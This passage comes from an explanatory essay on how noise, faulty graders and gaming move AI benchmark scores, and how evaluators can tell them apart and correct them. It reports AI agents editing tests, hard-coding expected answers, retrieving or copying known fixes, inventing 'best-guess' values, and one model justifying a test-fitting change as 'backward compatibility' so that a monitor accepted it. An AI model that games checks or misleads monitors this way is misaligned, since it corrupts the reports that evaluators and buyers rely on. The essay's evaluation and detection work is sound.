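| 12 | 26 | 22 | 4 |

The second row is probably closer to what developers do. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters like the two versions.

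A lead that remains after new votes may still come from gaming. A variant can keep winning because it is more useful or because voters reward its chatty style, and collecting new votes does not show which. A developer can also learn from the prompts it collects in private testing, and more votes would not remove the resulting gain. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the Arena's prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks showed little benefit.

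A fresh test also fails to remove inflation if it repeats the source of luck that the developer selected on. New matches scored by the same AI judge will not remove the advantage of a variant that happens to suit that judge. If a leaderboard keeps the votes from private testing and adds new ones, the inflation fades only gradually. Inflation of 11 points from the first 3,000 votes would fall to 5.5 after another 3,000 and to about 1 after another 27,000.

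Finally, the fresh test has to use the publicly available model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the Arena in April 2025, but users did not find it better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". More votes for that version would have confirmed its rank without measuring the quality of the one users had downloaded.

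According to The Decoder, LMArena defends pre-release testing as a legitimate way to find the variant that people prefer. This is a reasonable defence of the 22 points in the second row of the table if a reader wants to know about preferences. It does not justify the other 4 points, or the advantage over developers who enter one model and publish whatever it scores. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory testing privately in the period they studied. They recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each developer to about three variants at a time, which would cut the factor from 2.0 to 0.85.

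The score of a new model at the top of such a leaderboard may therefore be the best of an unknown number of scores. With thousands of human votes, luck accounts for perhaps 10 Elo of it. The larger uncertainty is whether the developer selected for something other than the ability readers care about.

### Server resources

Developers that run their own tests also choose the hardware. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, changing only the limits on memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic tried six configurations, from the strictest, in which the server reserved exactly the recommended amount and killed the program the moment it used more, to the most generous, which had no limit.

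| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented spurious failures, such as a server killing a program over a momentary spike in memory. The success rate barely changed, because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway.

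Beyond that point, the extra resources began to make the tasks easier. Infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an infrastructure error had succeeded, about two points of the increase must have had another cause. Anthropic attributes them to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites. On a task about fitting a statistical network, some models start by installing the standard Python data science tools and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

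The system controls how much memory it tries to use, but not how much it gets. A random memory spike that kills one run in twenty adds noise to any single run, and the average loss it causes is a fixed test error. The extra successes with unlimited memory are neither noise nor test error, because the system did solve those tasks. They are relevant to a buyer whose servers allow as much memory, but they mislead when a developer compares its own model's score without limits to a rival's score under strict limits. That comparison could show a six-point gap even if the models were equally good, and a developer that chose the best-scoring of several configurations would inflate its score further.

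The effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, Anthropic found that allowing five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. It also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when busy, but did not measure this. A developer can avoid the problem by reserving hardware for its tests, but outside evaluators usually cannot, so they may report a lower score for the same model.

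Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource limits for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher one at which the server kills the program. The two should be close enough that scores at either limit differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a higher limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition. However, the condition is easier to meet when the comparison is noisier. An evaluator who ran each configuration only a few times could find no clear difference between limits whose scores are actually several points apart, so the comparison needs enough runs to detect a difference that would matter.

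Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose settings low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses a task or exceeds its output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran into limits on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer output. Some of its lost points may therefore be due to the test set-up and some to the model's verbosity.

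The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had public solutions, which gave models a shortcut, and two were so easy that every current model always passed them. Removing the easy tasks lowers the average of any model that had been passing them, even though its ability hasn't changed. Because the release changed noise, systematic errors and opportunities for gaming together, nobody can attribute the difference between a model's scores on 3.0 and 4.0 to any one of them. The maintainers acknowledge this in their new version numbering. A change in the first digit means that old results are no longer comparable and evaluators must rerun the models, while a change in the second means that they only need to regrade existing work.

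### Graders that reject correct work

A system can also lose points because the grader requires something that the task never mentioned. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for such cases in February 2026. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, and in 26 they checked for features missing from the description. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

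The Decoder reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but it is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362. A system without inside knowledge that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

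In one of the flawed problems, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixes the bug correctly but gives the function another name will fail. In another problem, the original programmers fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

These flaws give an advantage to a system that has memorized the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. In its recorded reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1 and decided to add it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark over up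 to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official fixes, sometimes word for word.

This is good evidence that memory can help and that several developers' models remember some of the benchmark. It is weaker evidence about how much memory helps, because a model that can recite a fix when prompted may not use it during a test, and a model may infer a missing name from the surrounding code rather than remember it.

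In an invented example of how the two errors interact, 20 of 100 tasks each have a hidden requirement. System C would solve 80% of the tasks on a test without faults, but it remembers none of the hidden requirements. System D would solve 75% and remembers 12 of them.

| | Honest score | Fixed test error | Gaming gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80 | −16 | 0 | 64 |
| D | 75 | −15 | +9 | 69 |

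D scores higher than C although C is the better programmer. D's score is also lower than its honest score, even with nine points from memory. A reader who knew only that D had seen the tasks would probably conclude, wrongly, that 69 overstates its ability. Stating the hidden requirements in the task descriptions would remove both the penalty and this use of memory, though D might still benefit if it remembered whole solutions.

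Neither C nor D controls what the grader requires. The developer controls the training data, and the gain counts as gaming even though the developer may have collected the benchmark's source code along with millions of other public files, without considering the test.

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, published in July 2026, found many overly strict tests and incomplete task descriptions, which can make correct work fail, but also tests that checked too little and let unfinished work pass. The benchmark has 731 public tasks, and the best pass rate on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers named tests that checked too little as the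 main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Some of the broken tasks can be passed. A model that passes 80.3% of all tasks fails only 144, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents judged broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Some of those passes may be honest solutions that happened to meet an unstated requirement. Others may be due to lenient tests or memorized solutions, and the pass rate alone isn't enough to tell how many passes had each cause.

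OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive in the first audit, since contamination can make rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI listed its own model among the contaminated ones, and after the second audit it withdrew its earlier advice to use SWE-bench Pro. Anyone can also check the detailed examples. A failure on either benchmark is weak evidence that a system cannot program, and a gain of a few points near the top is weak evidence that it has improved.

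### Guessing

Some systems that cannot solve a task submit a guess. The Decoder lists guessing among the tactics in AISI's audit of cheating. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a fault in the task. The paper calls a task vulnerable if a system can pass it by random or partly informed guessing, for example because there are few possible answers. The two views are compatible, because passing this way requires both a system that guesses and a task that a guess can pass.

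On a multiple-choice test, the effect is easy to calculate. If a system knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance *g* of being right, its expected score is

p + (1 − p)g

With four options per question, a system that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% on average, compared with 50% if it leaves the rest blank. On 100 questions, the number of lucky guesses varies around 12.5 with a standard deviation of about 3. Averaging over more runs removes this variation but not the 12.5-point gain. Guessing also helps weak systems most. A system that knows 90% of the answers gains only 2.5 points, so a real gap of 40 points between the two systems shrinks to 30.

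If the instructions ask for an answer to every question, guessing breaks no rule, but the score still overstates what the system knows. In the hacking puzzles in AISI's tests, by contrast, the answer is a hidden string of letters and numbers, and a blind guess at a long one has practically no chance of being right. For example, none of the guesses that CAISI found on Cybench succeeded.

The chance of guessing a correct answer depends equally on the number of permitted attempts and the number of possible answers. A system has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing a three-digit code on one attempt. If the grader reports each failure and accepts another try, the system has an even chance of finding the code within 500 different guesses. This resembles the developer who tests 27 variants, except that here the system selects the result, within a single task.

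Partly informed guesses are the hardest to judge because they draw on real knowledge. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks AI agents to reproduce results from published astrophysics papers. In early runs, experts noticed that some agents had made up answers, including "best-guess" values to use when the analysis failed. An agent that knows astrophysics may guess a plausible number, and knowing what number to expect is a useful skill for an astronomer. But the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can carry out the analysis, so a correct guess is a false pass. Memorisation can make such guesses more accurate, and the paper reports memorisation rates below 9%.

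The researchers also gave agents papers that still contained the key results. Some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying the numbers, often after several failed attempts at the real work. After the researchers hid the results and improved the instructions, they saw no sign of guessing or copying in their final runs. The agents chose whether to make up an answer, but the evaluator's choices largely determined how often they did so and whether it worked.

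A developer can also influence guessing, because training that rewards correct answers and gives nothing for admitting failure will encourage a system to always submit an answer. Readers will find it most useful to compare a score with what guessing alone would produce. A score of 30% on a test with four options means that the system knew only about 7% of the answers if it guessed the others at random. If the answers were long, random strings, almost none of that 30% would come from guessing.

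## How to find out which of the two moved a score

Comparing a score with what guessing would produce can rule out guessing as the explanation. To choose among the other explanations, an evaluator can change the test and see whether the score changes, or read the record of what the system did. The table shows what to expect after a suspiciously good score, depending on its cause.

| What the evaluator does | Noise raised the score | A fixed test error raised it | Gaming raised it |
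|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the same test | The gain fades | The gain stays | The gain stays |
| Uses a new, equivalent test | The gain fades | The gain fades, unless the new test has the same fault | The gain fades, unless the new test has the same shortcut |
| Closes a suspected shortcut | Same result as an ordinary rerun | Same result as an ordinary rerun | Lower score than an ordinary rerun |
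| Raises the stakes | No change on average | No change | The gain tends to grow |
| Reads the transcripts | Lucky choices that differ from run to run | Wrong work that the grader passed | Use of a shortcut, though a memorised answer may leave no trace |

An evaluator can separate luck from gaming by repeating the original test and then using a new one. Gains from luck fade on repetition, but gains from gaming usually last until the test changes. For example, System A's lucky runs average out, while System B keeps its 12 points from the exposed answer file until the evaluator uses a new test without the file. Publishing the luckiest of many variants is an exception because it is gaming, but the gain still fades on repetition.

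A new test doesn't distinguish gaming from a constant error. If the old grader passed any answer on five tasks, replacing it with a sound one will lower the score, just as removing an answer file would. Transcripts can help, because they show whether the system looked for a shortcut or submitted poor work that the grader accepted.

The new test may also be harder than the old one, which would lower every system's score. An evaluator therefore needs to retest some systems that are not suspected of gaming and compare how far each group's scores fall.

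### A retest with control groups

The Chicago public schools ran a comparison of this kind in 2002. About 100,000 pupils took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills each spring, and the results helped decide which schools went on probation and which pupils had to attend summer school. Some teachers responded by changing pupils' answers. Jacob and Levitt helped the school system choose 117 classrooms for a retest (*Catching Cheating Teachers*, 2002). They looked for unusually large gains over the previous year and for suspicious patterns, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils.

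Specially trained staff gave the retest three to four weeks after the original. They used a different version of the exam and guarded the answer sheets. The table shows average changes in points; a pupil typically gains about 15 in a school year.

| Classrooms | Number | Reading: gain over the year | Reading: change on retest | Maths: gain over the year | Maths: change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
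| Large gains, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Large gains only | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random choice (both subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

(The other four classrooms were the subject of anonymous tips, and not every classroom retook both subjects.)

The two control groups rule out different innocent explanations. Some classrooms with very large gains will have been lucky, and their scores would fall on a retest even if nobody had cheated. But the classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers were just as likely to have been lucky, and they kept almost all their gains. Pupils might also have tried less hard on the retest because staff told them it would not affect them, but the randomly chosen classrooms heard the same message and lost only 2.3 points.

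The maths result is a fairer comparison than the more dramatic reading result. In reading, the suspected classrooms had gained 8 points more than the unsuspected ones with large gains, so more of their gain may have been luck that would disappear on a retest. In maths, the two groups had gained nearly the same amount, but the suspected classrooms lost 7.4 points more on the retest, or about half a year of learning. This difference may understate the effect of cheating, because a classroom suspected on one of the three maths sections had to retake all three.

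Over 80% of the most suspicious classrooms lost more than 7 points in reading, while no unsuspected classroom with large gains did, so the averages do not come from a few extreme cases. But some suspected teachers were probably innocent. The most suspicious classrooms kept a maths gain of 19.3 points, above the city average of 16.9. Jacob and Levitt explain that their method selected classrooms partly for large gains, so its false alarms tended to be classrooms that had really improved.

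The retest could not detect every kind of gaming. It was a new version of the same exam, so pupils whose teachers had drilled them in its format would have kept that advantage. A narrowly trained AI system likewise keeps its advantage on new questions of the same kind.

The warning sign that best predicted a fall on the retest was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Classrooms in the most extreme 1% on this measure lost about 10 points more. Identical blocks of answers look more incriminating, but they predicted a further fall of only about 3 points. The first sign could be useful for AI tests too, because an AI system that copies answers might pass hard tasks as often as easy ones. An evaluator would have to judge difficulty from other AI systems' results, since AI systems and people find different things hard.

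*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms in the same schools each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives. An AI evaluator can check for a similar response by comparing scores before and after a benchmark becomes important to buyers. But a rise is only weak evidence of gaming, because developers may also put more honest work into the ability being tested.

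### Benchmarks that developers report and benchmarks they ignore

An evaluator without a fresh version of a benchmark can compare results across existing benchmarks. If developers train for the benchmarks they advertise, or publish only flattering results, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on ones no developer mentions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

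Because 60% on one benchmark may be harder to reach than 80% on another, they first put all the results on a common scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

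Ho and colleagues counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had published a score on it. They selected nine such benchmarks and ten on which none of the eight had published a score, all created since 2024, and estimated the models' abilities separately from each set. To link the two scales, they included an anchor benchmark in both sets, using one anchor at a time.

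Models appeared 0.12 units more able on the reported benchmarks. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap is equivalent to two or three months of progress. To see whether chance could explain it, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks into two sets at random. Gaps of this size were common, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the split made no difference, and researchers conventionally require less than 0.05.)

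With only 19 benchmarks, the test could detect only a large effect, so this result does not show that gaming is rare. The average p-value was 0.22, which implies the gap would have needed to be very roughly 0.2 to 0.26 units to count as significant. Developers could therefore have inflated their models' apparent ability by about four months of progress without the test reliably detecting it.

A more basic problem is that the method estimates difficulty from the same scores. If gaming added *g* units to every model's apparent ability on the reported benchmarks, the formula would give

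σ(α(C + g − D)) = σ(α(C − (D − g)))

The right-hand side describes honest models taking benchmarks that are easier by *g*. The calculation cannot distinguish this case from gaming, so it would attribute the gain almost entirely to easier benchmarks. The anchor does not help, because its difficulty is fixed by convention in both sets. The test can therefore barely detect gaming that benefits all models equally. It could detect gaming that differs between models, but averaging the gap over all models dilutes the effect of a few that gamed heavily.

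The classification of benchmarks may weaken the contrast further. If one developer published a score on a benchmark, it counts as reported for all developers, even those that never trained for it. Developers may also have trained for benchmarks they did not report. When collecting data, Ho and colleagues favoured models that were not heavily optimised for a particular benchmark. This was sensible for measuring general progress, but it may have left out some of the clearest cases of gaming. Their data also end in 2025, before the models that do most of the cheating in the next example.

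*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* proposes damaging the questions instead of replacing them. One or more copies of a model rewrite each question, deleting useful information and adding irrelevant details, and another copy answers from the rewritten text alone. A model that works out its answers should score no higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals. The paper reports that many models did score higher, and suggests that fragments of the questions triggered memories of the benchmark.

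That explanation is plausible, but the test used only 100 questions. If damaging the questions changes the model's result on ten of them, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 3 points. An evaluator who tries different numbers of rewriters and looks for any gain is also likely to find one by chance. Several different rewrites may also help a model understand a question, even if each is worse than the original.

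### Closing the shortcut

If an evaluator suspects a particular shortcut, the most direct method is to block it and run the test again. The fall in score, compared with ordinary reruns, estimates the gap *G* between the scores with and without the shortcut.

Cursor, a company that sells AI coding software, did this with two benchmarks built from real bugs in public projects. Programmers have already fixed these bugs, so an AI system can sometimes find the solution on the web or in the project's history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a stricter harness that removes the project's history before the run and blocks all internet access except to package registries, the sites from which programmers install standard software components. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual:

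| System | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

"Max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much work the model does. On SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 20.7 points for Composer 2.5, but again by less than one point for Opus 4.6.

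Jain does not give margins of error. If single runs vary by about 1.5 points, as in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the smaller falls could be noise. But all 18 configurations that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual scored lower in the strict harness. If the true differences were zero, the chance of this would be about 1 in 260,000.

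The strict harness also changed the ranking. Opus 4.6 (max) rose from 15th to 8th of the 18, while Composer 2.5 fell from 9th to last. The standard scores would have misled a buyer who wanted a system for bugs that nobody had fixed yet.

However, some of the fall may come from losing legitimate help. Programmers read documentation, search for error messages and look through a project's history to see why someone wrote a line of code. The strict harness removes all of these along with the published fix. The tiny fall for Opus 4.6 suggests that this help did little for that model, but a newer model might use it better. Jain accepts that some evaluations include broad access as part of the task, and calls the fall a proxy for the combined effect of closing both routes.

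An evaluator could estimate the value of the legitimate help by running both harnesses on similar bugs from private projects, whose fixes are not on the web. If scores there fell by 3 points and scores on public bugs fell by 9, about 6 points would come from looking up the fixes. A narrower block also helps, because it leaves most of the web available for legitimate research. According to NIST, the company Scale AI blocked only Hugging Face, a site that hosted many of the benchmarks it was using, and still found that performance fell.

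Cursor also used an AI model to review the transcripts of Opus 4.8's 731 attempts on SWE-bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the known fix. Opus passed 637 tasks (87.1%), so about 400 of its passes used a retrieved fix. It passed only about 100 fewer tasks in the strict harness, so it apparently could have solved about three-quarters of those 400 without looking up the answer. As with Dreadnode's hacking puzzles, counting every cheated pass as a false one would greatly overstate how much gaming raised the score.

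Even the strict score may not measure ability accurately. Opus may have memorised some of the fixes, which would make the score too high. Blocking retrieval can also make the score too low, because some of SWE-bench Pro's faulty tests require unstated details that a retrieved fix would supply. Some of the 14.1-point fall may therefore come from those faulty tests.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings because its private benchmark, CursorBench, looks better if public benchmarks are unreliable, and because it competes with some of the companies whose models it tested. But the findings are also embarrassing for Cursor, because its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro. Outside evaluators can check the main claim by making the same two changes to their own harnesses. They may get different numbers, because Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a repair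 that removed future history from SWE-bench, and its model tried to cheat more often when told to work without stopping.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

An evaluator can block only the shortcuts they know about. Another approach is to make honest success impossible, so that any pass must have come from a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such an evaluation from existing coding tasks. Its "one-off" version changes the expected result of a single test. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The "conflicting" version adds a second test that contradicts an existing one.

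The instructions told systems to follow the written description and not to change the tests, so a system that obeys them scores zero, however able or lucky it is. Zhong and colleagues found that, under the strictest of several prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. Some systems edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted its calls and changed its answer on the second one.

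More recent models also differ widely. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Anthropic models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), compared with 5 of 90 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 60 for Haiku 5.5. None of the three models passed a conflicting task. The gap between Sonnet and Opus is far too large to be noise. Opus is larger than Sonnet and Haiku is smaller, so cheating did not simply rise with ability. Sonnet's 43% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9%, because Ghosh gave the models tools, while Zhong and colleagues' main LiveCodeBench results came from a harness without them.

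These rates measure a tendency to cheat, not how much cheating inflated a score on a normal test. If a system honestly solves 80% of a benchmark and cheats successfully on 54% of the rest, cheating adds about 11 points to its score. It would add less on the original SWE-bench, which hides its tests from the system. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on the impossible tasks to almost zero. They also found that systems cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which doesn't support the idea that systems cheat mainly when the work is hard.

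The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when a stricter prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. On SWE-bench, letting it end the run and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reuses ImpossibleBench tasks in experiments on groups of agents, includes such an exit in every condition. Without an exit, a system must either cheat or fail. A system may also behave differently because it recognises an impossible task as a test.

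Even a test for gaming can contain fixed errors. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) removed 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks from the SWE-bench set because the changes had broken the test files, some of which no longer ran. Zhong and colleagues had checked that each altered task failed both with the project's original fix and with no fix, but a broken file also fails in both cases, so it looks like a valid impossible task. Such tasks probably make the measured cheating rate too low, because writing code to satisfy the altered test no longer produces a pass.

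### From flagged transcripts to a cheating rate

When an AI model checks transcripts for cheating, the share it flags can be far from the share that contain cheating. The difference depends on the detector's sensitivity (the share of cheating transcripts it flags) and specificity (the share of honest transcripts it doesn't flag).

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating. The detector has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%.

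| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 6.1% of the transcripts, three times the true rate, and 49 of the 61 flags (80%) are false. It wrongly flags only one honest transcript in 20, but there are so many honest transcripts that the false flags outnumber the real ones.

The flagged rate is the sum of the two kinds of flag:

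flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.061 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.011/0.55, which recovers the true 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the medical test for it is imperfect.

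When cheating is rare, the estimated cheating rate is extremely sensitive to the detector's specificity. If the evaluator assumed a specificity of 94% instead of 95%, the same flags would imply a cheating rate of 0.2%. At 96%, they would imply 3.8%. The formula can also give a negative rate, which means that the detector raised fewer flags than expected from false alarms alone.

Few evaluators know the specificity this precisely. Ghosh tested an AI judge on 55 transcripts with cheating and 202 honest ones. The judge flagged all the transcripts with cheating and five of the honest ones, a false alarm rate of 2.5%. With so few honest transcripts, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. If the judge then flagged 4% of the transcripts from a new benchmark, the cheating rate could be from zero to about 3%.

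When cheating is common, sensitivity matters more. Ghosh also tested a set of fixed rules, which caught 27 of the 55 cheats and flagged five of the 202 honest transcripts. If the judge flagged 10% of a large collection, the corrected rate would be about 8%, compared with about 16% if the rules flagged the same share, because the rules miss about half of the cheating.

A monitor's sensitivity on one benchmark may not apply to another. Zhong and colleagues tested AI monitors on the passes from their impossible tasks, because every such pass was a known case of cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. In some of the missed cases, the model had given a plausible excuse. In one, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the software to prefer it. Claude Opus 4.1 made the software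 prefer the outdated setting and described this as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation.

The rate of false alarms also varies by task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) counted searching through installed software packages as possible cheating. Every model did this on a task that involved a broken build system, where inspecting the configuration is a normal part of the repair. A detector that is accurate on average could therefore be badly wrong on a benchmark with many such tasks.

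The definition of cheating also matters. Three of the five honest transcripts that Ghosh's judge flagged showed a model fitting its code to a faulty test in one of the supposedly normal tasks. The other two showed attempts to install software in a sandbox without internet access. Whether these count as false alarms depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. When checking for inflated scores, Shao and colleagues confirm a flag only if they find all three of their steps (exposure, use and credit) in the records. This should reduce false alarms, but it will miss cases where the records are incomplete.

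A detector also tends to miss cheating that its designers did not think of. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a way to find such cases by grouping similar actions and looking for groups that are much more common in one set of transcripts than in another. Comparing about 7,000 of GPT-5's actions on normal SWE-bench tasks with about 26,000 on impossible ones revealed several methods of cheating, including editing the tests and storing hidden information between calls. These methods were already known, so the result shows only that the comparison can rediscover cheating. A person still has to judge whether an unusual group of actions is cheating.

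Checking every flag by hand removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the cases the detector missed. In the example of 1,000 transcripts, a person who read all 61 flagged ones would confirm 12 cases and could report a rate of 1.2%, when the true rate is 2%. To estimate how many cases were missed, the evaluator has to read some unflagged transcripts too, and a small sample can't rule out a large number of misses. If 100 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts contained no cheating, the rate among all 939 could still be as high as 3%, or 28 cases, more than twice as many as the detector found. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean transcripts.

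## How to correct a score

The right correction depends on what moved the score. If the cause is noise, the evaluator can average more runs, report an interval, or adjust extreme results towards the average. If the cause is gaming, the evaluator should repair the test and run it again. If that is impossible, for example because the developer has withdrawn the model, the evaluator can work out the lowest and highest scores the model could have earned without gaming and publish both.

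### Shrinking extreme results

Shrinkage corrects for the luck behind top scores by moving every score towards the average of comparable systems, and it moves the noisiest scores furthest:

corrected score = average + (score − average) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

As in the calculation for the best of many variants, τ is the standard deviation of long-run scores, σ is the standard error of one score, and the fraction is the share of a lead that remains on a retest. Shrinkage therefore predicts the result of a retest.

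Suppose systems comparable to A average 55 points, with a τ of 6. A's lucky run gave 64 points with a standard error of 4.9, so the fraction is 0.6 and the corrected score is 60.4, close to A's honest score of 60. Shrinkage makes scores more accurate on average, but it can make an individual score worse. It would have moved A's unlucky run from 57 to 56.2, further from 60.

System B's score of 62 contains almost no noise, so it stays at 62. The formula counts B's 12 points from the exposed answer file as ability because they appear in every run. B was two points behind A's lucky run before the correction and is ahead of A after it.

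Shrinkage also helps with small samples. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network, built by AISI, in all 12 attempts. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a 100% pass rate, but 12 successes don't prove that a system never fails. A simple form of shrinkage adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, which gives 13 out of 14, or 93%. An exact 95% confidence interval for the original 12 out of 12 runs from about 74% to 100%.

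However, shrinkage underestimates systems that really are exceptional. With the figures above, a system whose long-run score is 70 would receive a corrected score of 64 on average after one run. Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities are looking for such systems, so they should publish the original score as well.

### Which runs to repeat or leave out

Evaluators often repeat runs that seem to have failed through bad luck. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times and often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. AI models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several reviewers check these before changing any scores.

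Such repairs are necessary, but they can accidentally raise the score. If a system has a 60% chance of passing each task and the evaluator repeats every failure once, the expected score rises to 84%. Few evaluators would do this openly. A more tempting mistake is to check only the failures for problems that would justify a repair.

Suppose that 100 runs have a pass rate of 60%, and 20 of their logs contain a network warning that had no effect on the result. About 12 of those 20 runs passed and 8 failed. An evaluator who reads only the logs of failed runs will blame the warning for those eight failures and repeat the runs. About five will now pass, which raises the score to almost 65%. Repeating all 20 runs would leave the expected score at 60%.

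Before seeing any results, the evaluator needs a rule that states which errors justify repeating a run and how many repeats are allowed. The rule should apply to passes as well as failures. A run that the server kills can't pass, so for these errors the rule also has to distinguish the evaluator's faults from the system's. The run may have been killed because the server was faulty or, as in Anthropic's experiments with memory limits, because the system installed more software than the task needed.

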